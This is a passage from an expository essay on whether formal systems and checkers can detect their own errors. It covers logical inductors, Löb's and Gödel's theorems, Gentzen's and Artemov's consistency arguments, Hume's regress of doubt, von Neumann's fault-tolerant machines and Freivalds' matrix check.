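| q-dialectical | Removes the sentence | Replaces the sentence |

A p-dialectical system has only one kind of alarm, so it treats every problem as a counterexample. Andrews and San Mauro proved that q-dialectical systems can arrive at sets of beliefs that no p-dialectical system can, which settled a question that Amidei and colleagues had left open. Researchers already knew that p-dialectical systems can do more than dialectical ones. The ranking changes if the systems have to obey classical logic. San Mauro reports in *Trial and error mathematics* that dialectical and q-dialectical systems then reach the same completions of theories, and that a p-dialectical system can reach a completion of PA that neither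 of the others can.

### Probabilities instead of assertions

At any given time, these systems either accept a sentence or don't. Mathematicians often have intermediate degrees of confidence in a conjecture, and these change as evidence comes in. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the general problem, known as logical uncertainty, as that of assigning something like probabilities to statements not yet proved or disproved.

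Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires complete certainty about every logical truth. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

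Their solution is a program called a logical inductor, which gives sentences probabilities and revises those probabilities every day. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, it might publish all theorems of PA with proofs of at most n characters.

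The only condition on a logical inductor is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit the market, which means making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of a sentence A is 40 cents and the price of not-not-A is 50 cents. These sentences are equivalent, so their shares must turn out to be worth the same. One of the strategies in the paper buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one, in quantities equal to the difference in price. The trader buys a tenth of a share in A for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in not-not-A for 5 cents, making a cent whether or not A is true. If the gap stayed this wide, the trader could repeat the trade every day and make unlimited profits. So a logical inductor must eventually close the gap, even if it was never given the fact that the two sentences are equivalent.

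To find suitable prices, the program combines many traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader wouldn't trade. Self-reference could make this impossible. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought shares in it below 50 cents and sold them at 50 cents or more would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out such strategies by requiring that a trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

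A logical inductor can recognise patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. If it has no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to a particular one being a 7. If two claims about a program's output can't both be true, it learns to give them probabilities that total at most 100 per cent, even before it can run the program.

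A logical inductor also treats consistency differently from a dialectical system, which has to choose between Con(PA) and its negation. If PA is consistent, it proves neither, and a logical inductor that learns its theorems from PA never becomes certain of either, even in the limit. But the inductor does become almost certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even for lengths far beyond what it has had time to check.

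Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses its resources inefficiently and may take extremely long to reach good probabilities. It also lacks a property they would want in an ideal reasoner, which should approach certainty about a true universal claim as it sees more and more instances. No computable method can meet this requirement for every such claim if its probabilities are also logically coherent in the limit. Jeroslow's theorem imposes much the same restriction on systems that accept or reject sentences instead of assigning them probabilities. A logical inductor doesn't meet the requirement, so if PA doesn't prove a true universal sentence, the inductor never approaches certainty about it, however many instances it checks.

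## Must a system be stronger to detect its own errors?

A dialectical system finds its own contradictions without help from a stronger system. Yet by Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove that it has no contradictions to find, unless it is inconsistent. These facts are compatible, because "detecting an error" can mean any of four tasks:

- checking a given proof for a step that breaks the rules;
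- exhibiting a contradiction when there is one;
- certifying that there is no contradiction;
- recognising a false theorem that never leads to a contradiction.

### Bad steps and contradictions

Checking a proof takes very little arithmetic. *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains that for any formal system T, number n and sentence A, Robinson arithmetic proves either that n codes a proof of A in T or that it doesn't. This holds even if T is far stronger, such as a set theory that covers almost all of mathematics, because the check concerns only the shapes of T's formulas.

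A contradiction is no harder to verify than any other proof, since it amounts to a proof of "0 = 1". Finding one may take a very long search, but it doesn't require stronger axioms. Russell, for instance, derived a contradiction from Frege's own axioms alone.

In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced a proof that PA is inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a mistake in it, and Nelson withdrew the proof. He added that the consistency of PA was still an open problem. Most mathematicians would disagree, but he was right that a mistake in one argument for inconsistency doesn't show that PA is consistent.

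### Löb's theorem

Logicians call the sentence "If T proves A, then A" a reflection principle for T. If T proved this sentence for every A, it would in effect prove that all its theorems are true. Proving it just for the case where A is "0 = 1" would be enough to show that T is consistent, because T refutes "0 = 1" and so the sentence amounts to "T doesn't prove 0 = 1".

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove "If T proves A, then A" only if it already proves A. His theorem applies to any T with enough arithmetic, such as PA. We write Prov(A) for the arithmetical sentence stating that A has a proof in T. The derivation uses three facts:

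- (a) If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A). (T can check the proof.)
- (b) T proves that if Prov(if A then B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B). (Joining the two proofs and adding one line gives a proof of B.)
- (c) T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)). (This is fact (a), proved inside T.)

Suppose that T proves "if Prov(A), then A". Gödel's method of self-reference gives us a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(S), then A". Then T proves each of the following:

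1. If Prov(S), then Prov(if Prov(S) then A). (This follows from the equivalence by (a) and (b).)
2. If Prov(S), then Prov(Prov(S)). (This is (c).)
3. If Prov(S), then Prov(A). (This follows from lines 1 and 2 by (b).)
4. If Prov(S), then A. (This follows from line 3 and our supposition.)
5. S. (Line 4 is what S is equivalent to.)
6. Prov(S). (This follows from line 5 by (a).)
7. A. (This follows from lines 4 and 6.)

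The textbook compares this to a bogus proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb turned this paradox into a theorem by replacing "true" with "provable", which arithmetic can express.

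Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proved Con(T), it would prove "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", and so it would also prove 0 = 1.

T does, however, prove the conditional "If n codes a proof of A, then A" for any particular number n and sentence A. If n codes a proof of A, then T proves A, and the conditional follows. If n doesn't, T proves that it doesn't, which also gives the conditional. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this first. So T proves each of these conditionals separately, but if T is consistent, it can't prove a general statement that covers them all, or even one that covers just those where A is "0 = 1".

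Gödel pointed out in his 1951 lecture that people contradict themselves if they claim to perceive with certainty that all the axioms of some system are correct and also believe that the axioms contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical fact that doesn't follow from them.

### How much PA can certify

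The simplest argument for the consistency of PA is that its axioms are true, its rules lead only from truths to truths, and "0 = 1" isn't true. PA can't express this argument, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's, no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all the sentences of arithmetic. But for any fixed limit on complexity, PA can define truth for the sentences within that limit. (Complexity here depends on how often "every" and "some" alternate.)

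This means that for any finite set of its axioms, PA can prove that the set is consistent, a result due to Andrzej Mostowski. For example, we can rewrite any proof of "0 = 1" from the first thousand axioms of PA so that none of its formulas is more complex than the most complex of those axioms. PA can then prove that every line of the rewritten proof would be true. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, no such proof exists.

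It follows that PA, if consistent, needs infinitely many axioms. If finitely many of them were enough to derive the rest, PA could prove those axioms consistent and so prove its own consistency.

PA cannot prove its own consistency, even though any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms and PA proves each finite set of its axioms consistent. It can even prove the general statement "For every n, PA proves that the first n axioms are consistent". But getting from there to "For every n, the first n axioms are consistent" requires assuming that what PA proves is true. That assumption is a reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove it.

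We can limit the length of the proofs instead of the number of axioms. For each n, there is a sentence stating that PA has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. If this sentence is true, PA can prove it by listing all the candidates and checking each one. But the number of candidates grows so fast with n that the resulting proof would be impractically long. Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) reports his result that, for many natural systems, the system's own proofs of these sentences need only grow polynomially with n, meaning no faster than a fixed power such as n² or n³. This is possible because a short proof contains only short formulas, so one definition of truth for short formulas covers all the candidates at once.

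Harvey Friedman and Pudlák also showed that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, the shortest proof has a length of at least n^ε once n is large. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that this implies Gödel's second theorem. If a system proved that it has no contradictions of any length, it could prove the sentence for n = 1,000,000 by putting that number into the general statement. The extra length depends only on how many digits n has, which is seven here. This grows more slowly than any power of n, so for large n the proof would be shorter than n^ε, which is impossible.

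*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary sceptic called Ulphia, who finds only claims about numbers of manageable size meaningful. A proof that PA has no contradiction short enough for people to write down would convince her that looking for one is a waste of time, as long as she accepts the principles used in the proof. But she may trust only some weaker system, and Pudlák and others conjecture that weaker systems have no short proofs of such claims. If they are right, any proof she could read in such a system would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

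### Does the certifying system have to be stronger?

A system that proves Con(PA) has to prove something that PA doesn't, but it doesn't also have to prove everything that PA proves, as a stronger system in the usual sense would. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof shows this.

Gentzen used ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Later ordinals include ω + ω, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and ε₀ is the first ordinal beyond every such tower of powers. Counting down from any ordinal, even an infinite one, always ends after finitely many steps. For example, the first step down from ω leads to a whole number, and however large that number is, only finitely many steps are left.

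Gentzen assigned every proof in PA an ordinal below ε₀. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. If PA had such a proof, we could repeat this step forever and get an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible.

*Proof theory* (Sieg, 1998) describes Gentzen's argument as fitting into a theory of arithmetic that lacks "every" and "some" but allows definitions and inductive proofs along the ordinals up to ε₀. PA can justify such reasoning up to each ordinal below ε₀ but not up to ε₀ itself. However, Gentzen's theory lacks PA's induction for properties defined with "every" and "some". So each system proves things that the other doesn't, and neither is stronger in the usual sense.

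This makes Gentzen's proof more informative than adding Con(PA) to PA as an axiom and then deriving it in one line. Someone who distrusts induction for complicated properties might accept induction for simple properties along a longer ordering. Others may find induction up to ε₀ harder to accept than PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent mathematicians from having a conclusive argument that a system is consistent.

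Logicians also compare systems by "consistency strength". Rathjen's *The art of ordinal analysis* measures it by the ordinals assigned to systems in work that began with Gentzen's proof. A system that proves another's consistency must be stronger in this sense, because two consistent systems can't prove each other's consistency if both contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's second theorem.

1. If T were inconsistent, some number would code a contradiction in T. S could check this number, so S would prove that T is inconsistent.
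2. S also proves Con(T), so S would then be inconsistent too.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2, so T proves "If Con(S), then Con(T)".
4. T proves Con(S), so it also proves Con(T). By Gödel's second theorem, T is inconsistent.

The same argument with the letters swapped shows that S is inconsistent. So PA can't in turn prove that Gentzen's system is consistent, even though PA proves some things that Gentzen's system doesn't. For the same reason, consistent systems can't form a longer circle in which each proves the next consistent.

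### Willard's weak systems

The conclusion that no system can prove its own consistency applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, and Dan Willard spent decades finding out how much is enough. *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (Willard 2001) starts from an old observation. We can use Stephen Kleene's method of self-reference to add the following axiom to any system T: "There is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with this sentence." The new system proves its own consistency in one line, but it is usually inconsistent, even if T was consistent. If T includes PA, Gödel's second theorem guarantees that the new system is inconsistent.

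Willard found weak systems for which the added axiom is harmless. They don't assume that any two numbers have a product, and some don't even assume that any two numbers have a sum, or that every number has a next one. They can express products using division, rounded down. For example, "7 times 8 is 56" becomes "56 divided by 8 is 7, and 55 divided by 8 is less than 7". In this form, they can prove every universal theorem of PA whose individual cases a machine can check. But they can't prove that any two numbers have a product.

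What a system must give up also depends on which kind of proof it certifies to be free of contradiction. An ordinary proof may use lemmas, so once it has established A and "if A then B", it can conclude B. A tableau proof, which may not do this, starts by assuming that the conclusion is false and breaks that assumption into simpler cases until every case is contradictory. Tableau proofs reach the same conclusions in classical logic but can be enormously longer. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) sets out what is possible. The negative answers in this table are for natural systems, since some very unusual ones behave differently.

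| What the system takes to exist in every case | Can it certify its ordinary proofs? | Can it certify its tableau proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the next number, nor sums, nor products | Some systems can | Some systems can |
| The next number and sums, but not products | No | Some systems can |
| The next number, sums and products | No | No |

Products matter because they produce large numbers quickly. If we start with 2 and double it ten times, we get 2,048, but if we square it ten times instead, we get a number with 309 digits. Roughly speaking, Gödel's argument requires a system to reason about proofs about its own proofs. The codes for these proofs are very large numbers, and a system that can't prove that such numbers exist can't complete the argument.

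Like Lucas, Willard thought that thinkers need some trust in their own consistency. He wanted to explain how people find the motivation to think at all if no reasonable system can justify confidence in its own consistency. His partial answer was a weakened reflection principle, in which some of his systems prove that if they prove A, then A holds for all numbers that aren't unusually large. But a person who believes that any two numbers can be multiplied isn't reasoning in one of Willard's systems, so the systems show at most that some self-trust is consistent, not that ours is.

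### Artemov's proof of consistency in PA

Sergei Artemov has argued since 2019 that PA does prove its own consistency and that logicians have misread Gödel's second theorem. In Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, consistency is not a single sentence but an infinite series of claims, one for each derivation D, stating that D doesn't end in a contradiction. He traces this view to David Hilbert, who in the 1920s had hoped to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means. A proof of the whole series then consists of a procedure that gives a proof of each claim, together with a proof that the procedure always works. Artemov calls the procedure a selector. Given a derivation D in PA, his selector does the following:

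1. It finds a number n such that D uses only the first n axioms of PA.
2. It constructs PA's proof that those axioms are consistent.
3. It adds the conclusion that D is not a proof of "0 = 1".

PA proves that, for every D, this procedure gives a correct proof. Artemov takes this to be a proof, within PA, that PA is consistent. The result doesn't contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because it isn't a proof of Con(PA).

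Mathematicians often prove things this way. To show in PA that a certain form of induction holds for every formula, a textbook explains how to construct a separate proof for each one. No single sentence of PA covers all the formulas. Artemov thinks anyone who accepts such proofs should accept his.

Artemov also gives an example suggested by a question from the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. It starts with PA, adds Con(PA), then adds the sentence stating that the enlarged system is consistent, and so on. PA^ω is the union of all these systems. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to one of the earlier systems, and PA^ω has an axiom stating that this earlier system is consistent. This looks like a proof in PA^ω that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov accepts it as one, although PA^ω doesn't prove Con(PA^ω).

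Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, also argues that Con(PA) was never the right way to express consistency. Some interpretations of PA's axioms include infinite numbers. In these, "every number" covers the infinite numbers too, but only ordinary numbers code actual proofs. He concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger statement than the consistency of PA. But on the ordinary reading, "every number" means every whole number, and Con(PA) is then true exactly when PA is consistent. The infinite numbers explain why PA can't prove Con(PA), but they don't change what Con(PA) means. The same objection could be made to any other universal sentence of arithmetic.

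PA's theorem about the selector is "For every D, PA proves that D is not a proof of 0 = 1". To conclude that no D is a proof of 0 = 1, we again need to assume that what PA proves is true. PA can make this inference for any particular D, but not for all of them at once.

Heck (2019) showed in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that proving a statement of that form requires very little. Let T be any system that includes Robinson arithmetic, and let n be any number.

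- If n doesn't code a proof of "0 = 1" in T, then T can check this and prove it.
- If n does code such a proof, then T is inconsistent. By explosion it proves everything, including "n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1".

Either way, T proves that n doesn't code a contradiction. A weak part of PA can carry out this argument for every such T, including PA with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. Artemov replied that he had already considered and rejected the notion Heck criticised. Heck answered that Artemov had rejected it only because it seemed to assume that PA is sound, and that this argument doesn't assume that.

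In later versions, Artemov explicitly excludes Heck's selector, which, given a real contradiction, uses it to prove that there isn't one. He calls such selectors "gerrymandered" and requires a genuine selector to come from a sound informal argument that each derivation is free of contradiction. He adds that his critics also make informal judgements, as when they refuse to count Rosser's version of "consistency" as real consistency.

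That is a fair point, but Artemov's own procedure doesn't do much better. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, extends the procedure to other systems, including the standard set theory ZF and every extension of PA whose axioms a machine can check. The theorem doesn't require the extension to be consistent, so it covers PA with "0 = 1" as an extra axiom. In that system "0 = 1" has a one-line derivation, yet the procedure constructs a proof that this line is not a derivation of "0 = 1". Artemov would say that the informal argument fails here because the extra axiom is false. But then we have to know whether the axioms are true before we can tell a good certificate from a bad one.

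Gadsby shows that a system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent if and only if T proves "If Con(T), then Con(W)". If W is T itself, this condition is "If Con(T), then Con(T)", which every system proves. If W is T together with Con(T), a consistent T has no selector proof that W is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently. Gadsby adds that the selectors this result provides may not meet Artemov's informal requirement. But the requirement can only rule out proofs, so adding it can't give T selector proofs of the consistency of any more systems.

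Grobner thinks that a selector proof is more than a separate proof for each derivation but less than a proof of Con(T), and that Gödel's theorem rules out only a proof of Con(T). This seems right as a description of the mathematics, but calling a selector proof a proof of consistency is a choice, and it has consequences for other results. For instance, PA can't prove that Hercules always wins a game in which he cuts heads off a hydra that keeps growing new ones. Artemov agrees that, by his standard, PA does prove this.

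Artemov also claims that his result undercuts Lucas and Penrose, because a machine can establish its own consistency by a selector proof. But he accepts that a consistent machine can't prove the formula Con(T). Lucas needs only one truth that he can see and the machine can't prove, so a selector proof doesn't remove his example. He still has to show that he can see it's true.

### What a system's own certificate is worth

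Suppose we doubt whether a system is consistent and then discover that it proves its own consistency. The proof is evidence of consistency only if a consistent system would be more likely to contain such a proof than an inconsistent one.

If the system includes PA and its certificate is a proof of Con(T), we should conclude that the system is inconsistent, because every inconsistent system with classical logic has such a proof and no consistent system that includes PA has one. If the certificate is a selector proof, or a proof of consistency in Rosser's sense, we can't infer from it whether the system is consistent, because consistent and inconsistent extensions of PA both have one.

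Willard's systems are consistent and prove their own consistency. But an inconsistent system with the same kind of added axiom would also prove its own consistency, so the evidence that Willard's systems are consistent comes from his argument outside them. That argument assumes the consistency of the system whose theorems they include, such as PA.

Artemov thinks this kind of objection misunderstands the purpose of an internal proof. On his view, we first need an ordinary mathematical argument that the system is consistent. Formalising that argument in the system then shows that the argument used no assumptions beyond the system's own. This is useful to someone who already trusts PA and wants to know what else they are committed to, but it doesn't help someone who doubts PA.

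A proof of Con(PA) in a different system can provide much more assurance, provided that we have independent reasons to trust that system. But it provides none to someone who trusts the system only because it is stronger than PA. If PA is inconsistent, then so is every stronger system with classical logic, and each of them proves Con(PA).

### A falsehood that never causes trouble

PA* is PA with a false axiom added, the negation of Con(PA). It is consistent if PA is, so no search through its theorems will find a contradiction. A stronger system can't expose the mistake either, because it proves everything PA* proves, including the false axiom, and could refute that axiom only if it were inconsistent.

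A system that corrects PA* must therefore leave out part of PA*. For example, PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom contradicts PA*. Both systems are consistent (assuming that PA with Con(PA) is sound, as most mathematicians believe), both include PA, and neither is stronger than the other. Their proofs don't show which system is right, so we have to ask which one is true of the ordinary whole numbers.

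Testing individual numbers doesn't settle the question, because we get the same result in PA* for each of them. Grobner proves more generally that if T is consistent and has enough arithmetic, it stays consistent when we add both the negation of Con(T) and every claim of the form "n doesn't code a contradiction in T". We can reasonably object that PA* never yields an example, but this doesn't prove PA* wrong, because many true existence claims also go without an example for a long time.

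PA* fails one internal test. Suppose that a reasoner who accepts PA* also trusts its theorems, and so adds the principle "If PA* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA* proves that PA* proves 0 = 1, so the reasoner gets a contradiction. If PA is sound, it passes the same test, because the corresponding principle for PA is true.

But some false axioms pass it too. Let R be PA plus every principle of the form "If PA proves A, then A", and let R* be PA plus the negation of Con(R). If PA is sound, then R is sound and Con(R) is true, so R* has a false axiom. Now suppose we trust whatever R* proves.

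1. If R* proves A, then PA proves "If not Con(R), then A".
2. The principles of R let us conclude that this conditional is true.
3. We have also accepted "not Con(R)", so A follows.

So R together with "not Con(R)" already justifies trusting R*, and this combination is consistent because R can't prove Con(R). A reasoner who started from R* could trust all its theorems and never reach a contradiction. To find the mistake, it would have to question an axiom that had never led to a contradiction, and it would need another source of information about the numbers, such as a consistency proof for R like Gentzen's.

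## Can a checker be simpler or less reliable than what it checks?

A consistency proof like Gentzen's helps only someone who can follow it correctly. Whoever checks the proof might make a mistake, and so might whoever checks that check. Checking also takes work, sometimes as much as the original task. So besides asking what a system can prove, we can ask how reliable a checker must be and how much work it must do.

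### Hume's regress

David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), granted that the rules of mathematics are infallible but pointed out that the people applying them aren't. Anyone who finishes a calculation should therefore also judge how often such calculations go wrong. Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, illustrates this with an error rate of 5 per cent. At that rate, a bookkeeper who gets 105721 should be 95 per cent confident of it.

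But a fallible person also made the estimate of 5 per cent. Hume thought that reason obliges us to add a doubt about that judgement, then a doubt about the new one, and so on forever. Since each doubt reduces our confidence, he concluded that nothing of the original belief would be left in the end. If every doubt removes 5 per cent of the remaining confidence, it goes from 95 per cent to about 90 and then 86. It falls below 50 per cent at the fourteenth doubt and below 1 per cent at the ninetieth.

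Hume didn't think anybody could live by this conclusion. He wrote that nature has determined us "to judge as well as to breathe and feel". After the first doubt or two, he thought, the reasoning becomes so strained that it stops affecting what we believe. He took this as evidence that belief is closer to feeling than to reasoning.

Later philosophers mostly criticised the argument. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove, who called it "one of the worst arguments" ever to fool a man of genius, and reports that Thomas Reid attacked it too. But Reid agreed with Hume that reason can't be defended by reason, which fits well with the limits on proving one's own consistency.

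### Why confidence need not dwindle

An endless series of doubts doesn't have to reduce confidence to zero. Suppose confidence starts at 100 per cent and the first doubt takes away 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, with each later reduction half the one before. Confidence then never falls below 90 per cent.

Hume could reply that nothing guarantees that the doubts shrink. But even doubts of constant size do less damage than he supposed. Multiplying 95 per cent by 95 per cent leaves out the cases in which the bookkeeper has misjudged her own reliability and the sum is right anyway. Suppose that each judgement has a 95 per cent chance of being right if the judgement above it is right, and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. With one doubt about the estimate, her confidence is

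0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275

and further doubts bring it to 91.7 per cent, then 91.3. It never goes below 10/11, which is about 91 per cent. Uncertainty about the error rate may not even lower her confidence at all. If the true rate is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 8 per cent, her chance of being wrong is still 5 per cent.

The conclusion is also odd if "probability" has its modern meaning, because the same regress would reduce the probability that 105721 is *wrong* to zero, and the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Hume probably meant that belief itself would disappear, since he describes the outcome as a "total suspense of judgment".

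The argument has recently found many defenders, who reject the objection that repeated reflection need not lower a probability. Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises the more fundamental objection that reason doesn't oblige anyone to continue the series. That seems right. The bookkeeper's 5 per cent comes from her record with past sums. A longer record might change that figure in either direction, but noting again that she is fallible adds nothing to the record.

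### A less reliable second opinion

Hume himself described checks that increase confidence. A mathematician becomes surer of a proof each time he rechecks it, and surer still when his friends and then other scholars approve it. Merchants arrange their accounts to make them more reliable than the accountant's skill alone would. These checks provide new evidence about the answer, whereas the doubts in the regress concern only the person who gave it.

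Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant, who gets one sum in five wrong, adds the same figures separately. Assume that the bookkeeper and the assistant make errors independently and, as the worst case, that whenever both are wrong they write down the same total.

| | Assistant right (80%) | Assistant wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper right (95%) | 76%: they agree | 19%: they disagree |
| Bookkeeper wrong (5%) | 4%: they disagree | 1%: they agree |

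On average, they agree in 77 cases out of 100, and the total is right in 76 of those. So agreement raises her confidence from 95 per cent to almost 99, although the assistant is four times as likely to err as she is. Disagreement lowers it to about 83 per cent (19 out of 23).

The average of these two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 95 per cent. This holds for any check, as long as the probabilities are coherent. She can't know before a check that it will reduce her confidence, because if she did, she should already be less confident.

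### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine when every part of it sometimes fails. He regarded error as "an essential part of the process" of computing rather than an outside accident. In his simplest model, each component fails with the same probability ε every time it operates, independently of everything else. He could assume ε is at most a half, because a component that is wrong more often than that can be treated as computing the opposite, and it would then be right more than half the time.

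Without any checks, errors build up in such a machine much as Hume expected doubts to. One of von Neumann's examples is a memory made of a single component that keeps a pulse going round a loop. If it fails in one cycle out of 100, then after 100 cycles it has only a 57 per cent chance of being in the right state. The chance falls towards 50 per cent, where the memory holds no information about its original state. Gács (1986) later noted that information stored anywhere in such a computation decays and needs active maintenance.

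Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of the machine and accept the answer that at least two give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy errs 1 time in 100, the majority errs about 3 times in 10,000, as with Penrose's voting robots.

But some component has to count the votes, and it can fail too. The result is then wrong if the voter works and the majority is wrong, or if the voter fails and the majority is right. Together these have probability

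ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If the voter also errs 1 time in 100, the result is wrong 1.03 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. No machine of this kind can be more reliable than its last component. Voting can still stop errors from building up. The table shows a signal that starts out wrong 10 per cent of the time and passes through repeated votes, each among three independent copies.

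| Voter's error rate | Start | After 1 vote | After 2 | After 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.03% |
| 20% | 10% | 21.7% | 27.2% | 30.9% | 50% |

Errors settle at a low level if voters fail less than one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting makes the signal useless. Components that compute between the votes add errors of their own, so von Neumann's proof for whole networks required components that fail less than 0.73 per cent of the time. The construction in his proof also roughly tripled the number of components for every further step in the calculation. A calculation 160 steps long would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which he estimated to be somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

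He found another method that needs fewer components and avoids the limit set by the last component. Each wire becomes a bundle of wires, which means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of them carry a pulse and "no" if at most 7 per cent do. After each operation, the bundle passes through a layer of restoring components. If the share of wires carrying a pulse is near 0 or 100 per cent, this layer moves it closer. The restoring components are no more reliable than the others, but no single one determines the answer. If components fail 0.5 per cent of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires goes wrong about 3 times in 100. With 10,000 wires, the chance of error is well below one in a billion. The method stops working if components fail more than about 1.07 per cent of the time, however large the bundles are.

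Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of the time, though perhaps not for a nervous system.

### When the copies fail together

All these figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose that once in 1,000 operations a surge in the power supply makes all three copies wrong at once, and that otherwise they err separately 1 time in 100. Even with a perfect voter, the majority is then wrong about 13 times in 10,000 instead of 3. Adding more copies can't bring the figure below 10 in 10,000, because they all share the power supply.

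Von Neumann called it more realistic to suppose that failures depend on one another and on the state of the network. Dependence can arise even within his own design, where a restoring component votes between three wires. If all three branch off from the same wire, they always agree and the vote is pointless. He put a scrambled connection before each layer to bring together wires from different sources. He suggested one scrambling but left open how to choose one that could be shown to work.

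Scrambling the wires does not protect against a mistake in the design, because every copy makes the same mistake and the majority vote accepts it. The same is true of a false principle that all of Penrose's robots share. For example, three calculators running the same program that drops a carry will all give 105621 for Turing's sum, instead of 105721.

### Checking a product without multiplying

The assistant and the three copies all redo the whole job, so checking takes at least as much work as doing it. Some answers, though, are much easier to check than to find. It took 92 years for someone to discover that Fermat's number 4294967297 is 641 × 6700417, but anyone can confirm it on paper in a minute.

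A less obvious case is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two tables A and B with n rows and n columns, we go along each row of A and down each column of B, multiply the matching entries, and add up the results. The product has n² entries, and each takes n multiplications, which makes n³ in all. Somebody hands us a table C and says that it is the product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this, which the course notes *CSE525* describe as one of the first published uses of randomness in algorithms:

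1. Choose a column r of n random 0s and 1s, for example by tossing a coin for each.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two columns are the same, and reject it if they differ.

The test takes only three multiplications of a table by a column, each needing about n² steps (Raskhodnikova, *Randomness in Computing*, 2022), and it never computes AB.

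Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose that C has 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

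A correct product always passes, so a rejection proves that C is wrong. A wrong product passes at most half the time, whatever its size. If an entry of C is wrong and all the other random digits are fixed, changing the digit that multiplies this entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two columns in the entry's row. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error. Twenty independent trials therefore miss a wrong product less than once in a million times.

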